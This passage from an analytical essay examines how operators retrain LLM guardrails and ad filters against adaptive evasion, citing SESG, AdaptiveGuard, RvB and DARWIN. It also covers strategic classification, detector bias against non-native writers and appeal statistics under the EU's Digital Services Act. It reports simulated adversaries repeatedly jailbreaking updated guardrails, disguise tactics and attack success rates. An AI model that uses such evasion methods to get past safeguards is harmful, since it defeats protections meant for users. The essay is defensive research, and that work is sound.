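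SESG then keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. The deployed guardrail judges each example eight times, and an example counts as hard if the guardrail errs at least once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. SESG keeps at most one easy example for every four hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles worse, and at most one for every two hard ones for the label it handles better.

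Ming and colleagues tested this choice on gambling. The earlier guardrail had missed most of the harmful requests, so it handled the harmful label worse.

| Training examples for gambling | Harmful requests caught | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Hard examples only (2,080) | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Hard and easy, with the two rates swapped (2,980) | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
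| Hard and easy, as designed (2,740) | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |
| Everything generated (4,000) | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |

Judging by the totals, about 1,520 of the hard examples were harmful and 560 were harmless. A guardrail trained on those alone received nearly three harmful requests for every harmless one, which may have made it more likely to reject gambling talk in general. The designed mix still had more than two harmful examples for each harmless one, so the proportions can't be the whole explanation. The easy examples probably also preserved distinctions the guardrail could already make.

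This is a warning for an operator who trains on resubmission chains, which consist largely of hard cases. The results give weaker support for SESG's exact recipe, because training on all 4,000 examples worked nearly as well. On one of the new disguises, the F1 score was 98.44 with the selected examples and 98.46 with the full set. The practical advantage of selection is a smaller training set.

In real use, the gap between the guardrail trained only on hard examples and the one trained on the designed mix would also be wider than their F1 scores suggest. Judging from the figures, the gambling test had roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. In the earlier example of a million inputs with 1% violations, a false positive rate of 8.77% would mean about 87,000 wrongful rejections, compared with about 15,000 at 1.50%. The F1 scores would be 17 and 57 instead of 90 and 99. Most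 traffic has nothing to do with gambling, and the guardrails would probably make fewer errors on it, but an operator can't tell from a half-harmful test how many of a guardrail's rejections will be correct.

Qi and colleagues found an even larger effect from harmless examples. In each of DARWIN's 20 training rounds, 450 of the 500 examples were harmless, and half of those were disguised in the same ways as the attacks. The finished guardrail rejected 1.2% of a set of everyday questions about physical objects and 20% of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. Those rates rose to 18.5% and 41% when the harmless examples were left undisguised, and to 41.8% and 75% when training included no harmless examples.

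Both of the altered guardrails caught more harmful requests than the original. Judged by attack success alone, they would have looked like improvements.

The AdaptiveGuard results have the same problem. Yang and colleagues updated the guardrail on harmful prompts and measured how many further harmful prompts it blocked. A guardrail that had learned to reject every input in an unusual format would have scored perfectly. They also checked whether accuracy fell on ordinary prompts, but those prompts were in plain language.

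### Adding protection without losing it

In the earlier example with two tactics, an operator who trained only on the latest evasions let the adversary return to an old tactic. SESG avoids this by keeping the selected examples from every past threat and retraining from the base model each time. If a round goes badly, the operator can discard it and return to the previous version.

The table follows F1 through six updates, one for each threat, in the order in which they occurred.

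| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second new disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third new disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

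Nearly all the protection lasted, with no score falling by more than 0.6 points between its own update and the end. Over the same period, scores rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth.

But retraining SESG on threats it had seen gave it limited protection against later ones. The score for each threat after the first had risen by only three to eleven points before SESG trained on it. The third disguise still scored below 70 after five rounds of retraining, then jumped to 97.

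SESG releases a new version automatically if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score on each older threat has dropped by no more than five points. The rule compares each version only with its predecessor, so the score on an older threat could fall a few points every round without stopping a release. That did not happen over these six rounds, but an operator running dozens of rounds would also want a fixed minimum score for each threat.

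Cumulative training also takes more compute as threats accumulate. SESG keeps 50–70% of each batch of 4,000 examples, so 14 threats add between 28,000 and 39,000 to the original guardrail's roughly 200,000. At the same pace, a year of new threats would add about as many examples as the guardrail started with. Retraining on that much data is manageable for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but harder for a large one.

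AdaptiveGuard retrains with less compute by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning blocked nearly all of the new attacks. On ordinary prompts, the median F1 was 85 with LoRA and 80 with full fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues also updated one guardrail on ten attacks in succession. When training ran to the end for each attack, the guardrail blocked every test example. However, they tested it on each attack after that attack's update, so the result does not show that it still blocked the first attack after the tenth update.

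The systems with simulated adversaries provide better evidence on this point. RvB adds new rules to its existing ones, and its later versions blocked attacks from earlier rounds more often than its earlier versions did. DARWIN continues training from its last version and includes undisguised requests in every round, and its later guardrails also resisted earlier attackers better. An adversary who returned to an old tactic would have gained little against either system.

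### When the adversary attacks the updated guardrail

Over about two months, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-generating models handled poorly, and Sangfor's staff took over after SESG failed twice. This is a strong record for a system in daily use. But a threat counts as closed once the new guardrail passes SESG's checks, which don't include an adversary who responds to the update.

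Ming and colleagues did test the final guardrail on attacks reproduced from published research on the three disguises. It scored between 92 and 97, although SESG had never trained on those versions, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's own traffic. But these attacks, like Peng and colleagues' unseen variants, were fixed collections, so they can't show what an adversary would find by probing the new guardrail.

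Huang and colleagues ran that test in RvB. In each of four rounds, the simulated adversary could make up to 30 attempts per harmful request against the current guardrail. An LLM then studied the successful attempts and wrote more general rules to block them, and the adversary attacked the updated guardrail in the next round.

At first, the guardrail stopped none of the requests, and the adversary needed an average of 1.50 attempts for each success. By the fourth round, the guardrail stopped 45% of requests, and the rest took an average of 11.09 attempts each to get through.

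The same final guardrail blocked 99% of the sampled prompts from one fixed public benchmark and all of those from another. The first benchmark was too easy to be very informative, since the original guardrail had already blocked 96% of the prompts. An operator who relied on such benchmarks would conclude that evasion was nearly solved, even though an adaptive adversary was succeeding more than half the time.

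RvB's defences improved over the four rounds, whereas the guardrail in FORK stopped improving after two of its four updates. Four rounds are too few to tell where RvB would level off. Huang and colleagues also made the adversary's task easier in one respect by placing an LLM with weak safeguards of its own behind the guardrail. False positives stayed very low, but they were measured on the same harmless prompts used to check each set of rules.

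The attacks were cheap in every round. At public prices, the fourth round would have cost about $4.31, including the defender's share, compared with $1.00 for the first. So the extra work would hardly deter an adversary with an automated system.

DARWIN's results distinguish the two kinds of test most clearly. For the fixed test, Qi and colleagues excluded whole families of attacks from training, grouping them by how they work and not just by their wording. They combined 30 excluded strategies with 100 harmful requests and tested every version of the guardrail on the same prompts. The attack success rate fell from 54% against an early version to 26% against the last.

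Two comparisons suggest that much of this improvement came from training against an adversary that kept developing new strategies. When Qi and colleagues trained a guardrail against an adversary whose strategies never changed, the unfamiliar attacks still succeeded 49% of the time. When the adversary acquired new strategies but did not use the guardrail's responses to develop them, the attacks succeeded 38% of the time. As with the malware detectors, training on more varied attacks gave better protection against attacks not seen in training.

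Even a 26% success rate is high when an adversary can try again. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, three attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success.

In DARWIN's other test, saved versions of the adversary attacked saved versions of the guardrail, with up to 60 attempts per harmful request. Newer guardrails resisted older adversaries better, and newer adversaries succeeded more often against older guardrails. One of the later adversaries succeeded on 84% of requests against the earliest saved guardrail. Operators face this situation between updates, when the guardrail stays the same while adversaries continue to develop. The 84% is not directly comparable to the 26%, because it allows many attempts per request instead of one.

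Training against one evolving adversary also gave little protection against a different one. Qi and colleagues tested their adversary on four LLMs that other researchers had hardened by training them alongside simulated attackers, and it succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests. Those defences were built into the LLMs rather than into a separate guardrail, but the result resembles what happened to malware detectors trained on a single attack.

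### How long each evasion lasts

If retraining can't prevent the next evasion, its value depends partly on how quickly it ends the current one. SESG handles a typical threat in about 16 hours: two for people to confirm it and prepare the evidence, five to generate examples, three to check and select them, and six to train. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues studied needed another stage of training, which brought the total to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff previously took 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four a month.

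Suppose a new evasion appears every 240 hours, or about three times a month, and works until the operator patches it. The guardrail is then exposed 7% of the time if a patch takes 16 hours, and 10% of the time if it takes 24 hours. With manual patching, it is exposed between 17% and 38% of the time.

Sangfor's actual pace was faster, with fifteen threats in two months, or about one every 98 hours. If they had arrived at even intervals, the exposure would have been 16–25% with SESG and 41–92% with manual work. At 92%, staff would barely have finished one patch before the next threat arrived.

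These figures measure time from when someone reports the evasion to the operator, and discovery may take longer than patching. SESG's automatic search requires a cluster of 30 conversations, which takes three days to accumulate if an evasion appears in ten conversations a day. Adding 72 hours to each patch in the 240-hour example raises the exposure to 37% with SESG and to 47–68% with manual work. Halving the discovery time would then reduce exposure by 15 percentage points, compared with about three for halving SESG's patching time.

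An adaptive adversary may start looking for a new evasion as soon as the old one stops working, so evasions don't arrive on a fixed schedule. Suppose the defender takes D hours to discover an evasion and P hours to patch it, and the adversary then takes F hours to find another. Some evasion works for (D + P)/(D + P + F) of the time. With D at 72, P at 16 and F at 24, this is 79%. If patching were instant, it would still be 75%.

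Making the search harder helps much more in this example. If retraining made the adversary's search take seven times as long, roughly the increase in attempts that RvB achieved, F would be 168 hours and the exposure would fall to 34%. This assumes that every attempt takes the same time and that the adversary doesn't already have a second evasion ready. An adversary who does can use it immediately, so F is zero and some evasion always works, however quickly the operator patches the last one.

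The share of time exposed is also only a rough measure of harm. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs sustained access to do serious damage. A prohibited ad that runs for 16 hours reaches fewer people than one that runs for 90. But if an LLM gives someone dangerous instructions, the first answer may be enough to cause harm, and a patch that arrives 16 hours later can only block later requests.

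## What happens to honest authors who are rejected?

When a filter rejects an honest advertiser's ad, the advertiser usually changes it and submits it again, just as an adversary does. A changed resubmission is therefore not evidence of bad faith.

Suppose a filter rejects three ads for food supplements. The first claims that a supplement cures diabetes, which the policy forbids, and its author deletes the claim. The second says that the supplement does not cure diabetes, which the policy allows, but the filter rejected it because of the word "cure", so its author rephrases the sentence. The third makes the forbidden claim, and its author moves the claim into an image that the filter reads poorly. The filter accepts all three new versions, but only the first two comply with the policy.

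| Type of revision | Rejected version | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Correction (first ad) | Violation | Permitted |
| Rewording (second ad) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Disguise (third ad) | Violation | Violation |

An operator who labels every rejected version a violation and every accepted version permitted treats all three revisions as corrections. The retrained filter then learns from the second ad that a harmless disclaimer breaks the rules, and from the third that a false cure is acceptable inside an image. If the operator instead assumes that everyone who resubmits is evading and labels every final version a violation, the filter learns to reject the first author's corrected ad, which already complies with the policy and leaves the author nothing to fix.

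Corrections are the easiest to recognise, because they change what the ad tells a customer. Rewording and disguise both keep the message and change its form, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by comparing the two versions and has to judge the first version against the policy. Checking for conserved features, such as a link to a page that sells the banned product, also helps.

An author's behaviour is a weaker signal because honest agencies and newcomers also submit many similar versions. It can help an operator choose which resubmission chains to review first, but it doesn't show whether an ad breaks the rules.

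### One edit, two kinds of writer

Software that tries to detect AI-written text shows how similar honest and dishonest revisions can be. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays. The detectors were almost always right about 88 essays by American eighth-graders, but they flagged more than half of 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives an average false positive rate of 61% for the TOEFL essays.

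Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 (20%) by all seven. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3% of the essays. A writer flagged by one detector was therefore likely to be flagged by another.

Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, which means that a language model could easily predict their wording. Liang and colleagues suggest that detectors penalise writers with a limited range of expression. The detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers used ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and they flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

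Rewriting also helped AI-generated essays evade detection. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write college admission essays and then revise them in more literary language. The detection rate fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%. Using AI to make the wording more elaborate thus cleared honest writers but also hid AI-written text, so a detector's operator couldn't tell from the edit alone which had happened.

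These results are from 2023 and don't measure how often current detectors make such errors. The TOEFL writers and the eighth-graders also differed in more than their native language. However, the reversal after ChatGPT changed the word choices suggests that vocabulary was at least part of the cause.

### When changing an input is worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models honest and dishonest revision alike as a Stackelberg game in which the operator moves first. Acceptance is worth 1 to an author and rejection is worth −1, so an author whose input is rejected changes it only if the effort of reaching an accepted version subtracts less than 2 from the payoff. The operator tries to make the decision that would have been correct for the original input.

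One of their examples is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose it wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, each book costs €10, and admission is worth €2,000 to every family. If the school requires 101 books, even a family with none can buy them for €1,010. The school should instead require 300. A family with 100 books would then have to spend €2,000 and would gain nothing, while any family with more than 100 could get in for less than €2,000.

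The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but a family that already had 150 books has to buy 150 more that nobody will read.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an operator can efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier when the costs of changing features have a simple structure, as in the books example. For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using estimated costs for each feature. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers made only small changes and the cost estimates were somewhat wrong.

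### What strictness costs deserving authors

The 150 unread books are an example of what Milli, Miller and colleagues call social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). They define it as the average minimum cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to incur to get it. A classifier's accuracy doesn't measure this cost. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, an operator who raises the threshold for acceptance to become more accurate against strategic authors also increases the social burden.

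Suppose the chance that an ad is permitted, given its features, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across ads. Acceptance is worth 1 unit to each author, and raising an ad's apparent chance by 0.2 costs 1 unit, with smaller changes costing proportionally less. If nobody changed their ads, the best rule would be to accept those with a chance of at least 0.5, and 75% of decisions would be correct. The table shows what happens when authors make every change worth its cost and these changes don't affect whether their ads are really permitted.

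| Chance required for acceptance | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.57 |

Raising the bar to 0.7 recovers all of the lost accuracy but nearly triples the burden. Raising it to 0.6 recovers three of the four lost percentage points and adds less than half as much burden. Milli and colleagues argue that operators who take the burden into account will usually want a compromise like this.

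The burden can also fall more heavily on some groups. If one group's costs are κ times another's and the groups are otherwise identical, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the better-off group's burden. With costs twice as high, the gap in the example grows from 0.21 to 0.57 as the bar rises from 0.5 to 0.7. An advertiser who has to pay a translator for each revision might have these higher costs.

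Equally deserving people can also appear less deserving in one group than in another. Milli and colleagues describe an employer who treats grammatical errors in a job application as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who isn't a native speaker may make the same errors, so raising the standard makes acceptance harder for that applicant than for an equally qualified native speaker. In a sample of about 300,000 US credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In simulations with these scores, raising the score required for a loan always widened the gap in burden.

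Helping the disadvantaged group pay for changes could make everyone worse off, according to a concurrent study that Milli and colleagues cite.

### Making corrections worthwhile

An author who deletes a false claim of a cure from an ad makes the ad more deserving of acceptance, but Milli and colleagues assume that changes never have this effect. If a stricter filter leads to more such corrections, they may justify some of the burden it puts on honest authors.

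Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can encourage real improvement. In their main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to both. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

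If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could make the student study. The student could get the same two points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever no such substitution is possible, some weighted sum of the scores will encourage studying.

An ad filter could use the same principle by checking the text, the image and the page that the ad links to. Removing a false claim fixes all three, while disguising it takes separate work on each. If the disguises take longer than the correction, weighting the three checks suitably can make correcting the ad more attractive than disguising it. Changing the weights may not achieve this if an LLM can produce all three disguises in a few seconds. The principle also applies only to authors who would be satisfied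 with a compliant ad, which excludes anyone whose only product is banned.

Resubmission may give corrections a further advantage. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes Harris and colleagues' multi-round version of the model, in which real improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming doesn't. This lets the decision-maker encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Similarly, an advertiser who has removed a false claim doesn't have to remove it again after each retraining, whereas an evader may need a new disguise.

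These results assume that authors know how their changes will affect their scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops this assumption, since a classifier may be secret or too complex to understand. An honest author who doesn't know what caused a rejection may delete something harmless and leave the problem in place. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that secrecy favours insiders who know how a system works. But the experiments with guardrail messages showed that an explanation that helps an honest author can also help an adversary.

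### Choosing between strict and lenient

A strict threshold is easiest to justify when accepting a bad input does lasting harm. A scam ad can cost someone their savings within an hour, and removing the ad doesn't return the money, but a platform can restore a wrongly rejected ad the next day. The case for strictness is stronger because evaders will adjust to whatever threshold the operator sets.

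However, honest authors usually far outnumber evaders, and in the earlier example with overlapping scores, catching every violation meant rejecting a fifth of honest ads. Evaders may also cope better with a strict filter, because they can automate their revisions and treat rejections as a routine part of business, while a shop owner with one ad may give up after the second rejection. A stricter filter could then drive away more honest advertisers than evaders.

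Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how many more violations it stops after authors have responded, and on how much harm a rejection does to an honest author. Suppose it would reject 1,000 more violating ads and 5,000 more permitted ones. If nobody responds, it is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If authors disguise 600 of the violating ads and get them accepted, the stricter threshold stops only 400 more violations, and a missed violation has to do more than 12.5 times as much harm.

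Suppose the platform also restores 4,000 of the permitted ads on appeal, quickly enough to prevent four fifths of the harm to their authors. The harm to honest authors then equals that of 1,800 permanent rejections instead of 5,000, and the required ratio falls to 4.5. An operator with fast and accurate appeals can therefore justify being stricter.

The best threshold can also change over time. Authors need time to learn how a new classifier works, so Milli and colleagues suggest starting with the ordinary threshold and raising it gradually as authors learn.

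### What reversal rates can't show

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions, first through the platform itself and then through an independent out-of-court body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

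Platforms differ greatly in how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online retailer SHEIN. These figures are approximate, since in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found problems with the data from all eight platforms they examined.

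A reversal rate of 39% doesn't mean that 39% of rejections were wrong. Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten of its removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake. TikTok's checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. These estimates come from the companies themselves and cover different sets of decisions from the DSA figures, but they don't necessarily contradict the high reversal rates.

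Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 24,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 2.4%. Half of the wrongly treated authors appeal and win, and 14,000 authors whose posts were rightly removed appeal and lose. The platform reverses 12,000 of 26,000 appeals, or 46%. But if only a tenth of the wrongly treated authors had appealed, the same 12,000 reversals would imply 120,000 wrong removals, an error rate of 12%. The reversal rate is 46% in both cases, so we can't work out the error rate from it alone.

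Most moderation decisions are never appealed. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied recorded about 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025. By Maynard's figures, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube decided about 38 million complaints in the same period, or roughly one for every 17 decisions. The comparison is rough, partly because some complaints come from people who want someone else's content removed.

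Authors may have good reasons not to appeal. Rewording an ad can take a minute, so an author whose permitted ad was misread may do that instead of appealing and never appear in the appeal figures. Others may find the appeal process unusable. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not comply with the law. Appealing can also carry a risk. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users in half a year for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. That figure also suggests that YouTube receives many bad appeals, which could help explain its low reversal rate.

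Even fewer authors go on to an independent body. Maynard reports that out-of-court bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of cases, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that defaults inflate this figure. This body made about 10,300 decisions in a year, and in 72% of them the user won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Including these defaults, users won 88% of the time. When the body could examine the content, it ruled against the platform in 59% of cases.

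In disputes about removed content, that figure was 52%. It was higher, 65 of 100 cases, for restricted goods and services, the category closest to ads for banned products. Those 100 cases came from users persistent enough to pursue a second appeal, so they are weak evidence about ordinary removals.

### Using appeals as training labels

An appeal can provide a corrected label if the reviewer applies the original policy to the original version, ideally without seeing the classifier's decision. That version then enters the training data as permitted if the author wins, or as a confirmed violation if the author loses. Rejections that nobody appealed should remain unlabelled.

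An operator shouldn't turn every reversal into a label, though, because a reversal by default is made without judging the content. When Appeals Centre Europe could examine the content behind account suspensions, it overturned only 35% of them. If it would have overturned the same share of its default cases after examining the content, labelling that content as permitted would be wrong 65% of the time.

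A reversal can also depend on new information or come with a condition. If a seller wins an appeal by providing a missing safety certificate, the original listing may still have broken the rules. Appeals Centre Europe found that Facebook should restore an artistic nude photograph but show it only to adults. Labelling that photo simply as permitted would train a classifier to allow such images to be shown to children.

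A sudden rise in successful appeals can reveal a larger problem. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. An operator in that position should exclude all the affected rejections, including those nobody appealed, from training until someone has reviewed them.

Appeals can also uncover violations that a classifier accepted. Appeals Centre Europe examined more than 2,100 disputes about content that platforms had left up, and ruled against the platform in 63% of them, and in 70% of those about hate speech. Some of this content may have been designed to evade classifiers.

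The results of appeals, like Bluesky's corrections of spam labels, may arrive only after several rounds of retraining. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, which would be too late for an advertiser with a seasonal offer.

Labels from appeals also over-represent groups that appeal more. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 non-native speakers, and 20% of the native speakers appeal but only 5% of the non-native speakers do. If every appeal succeeds, the operator gets 200 corrected labels from native speakers and 50 from non-native speakers. Retraining on these labels may then help non-native speakers less, and they are the group less able to contest rejections. The weighting described earlier would count each label from a non-native speaker four times, but the operator would have to audit unappealed rejections to find that number.
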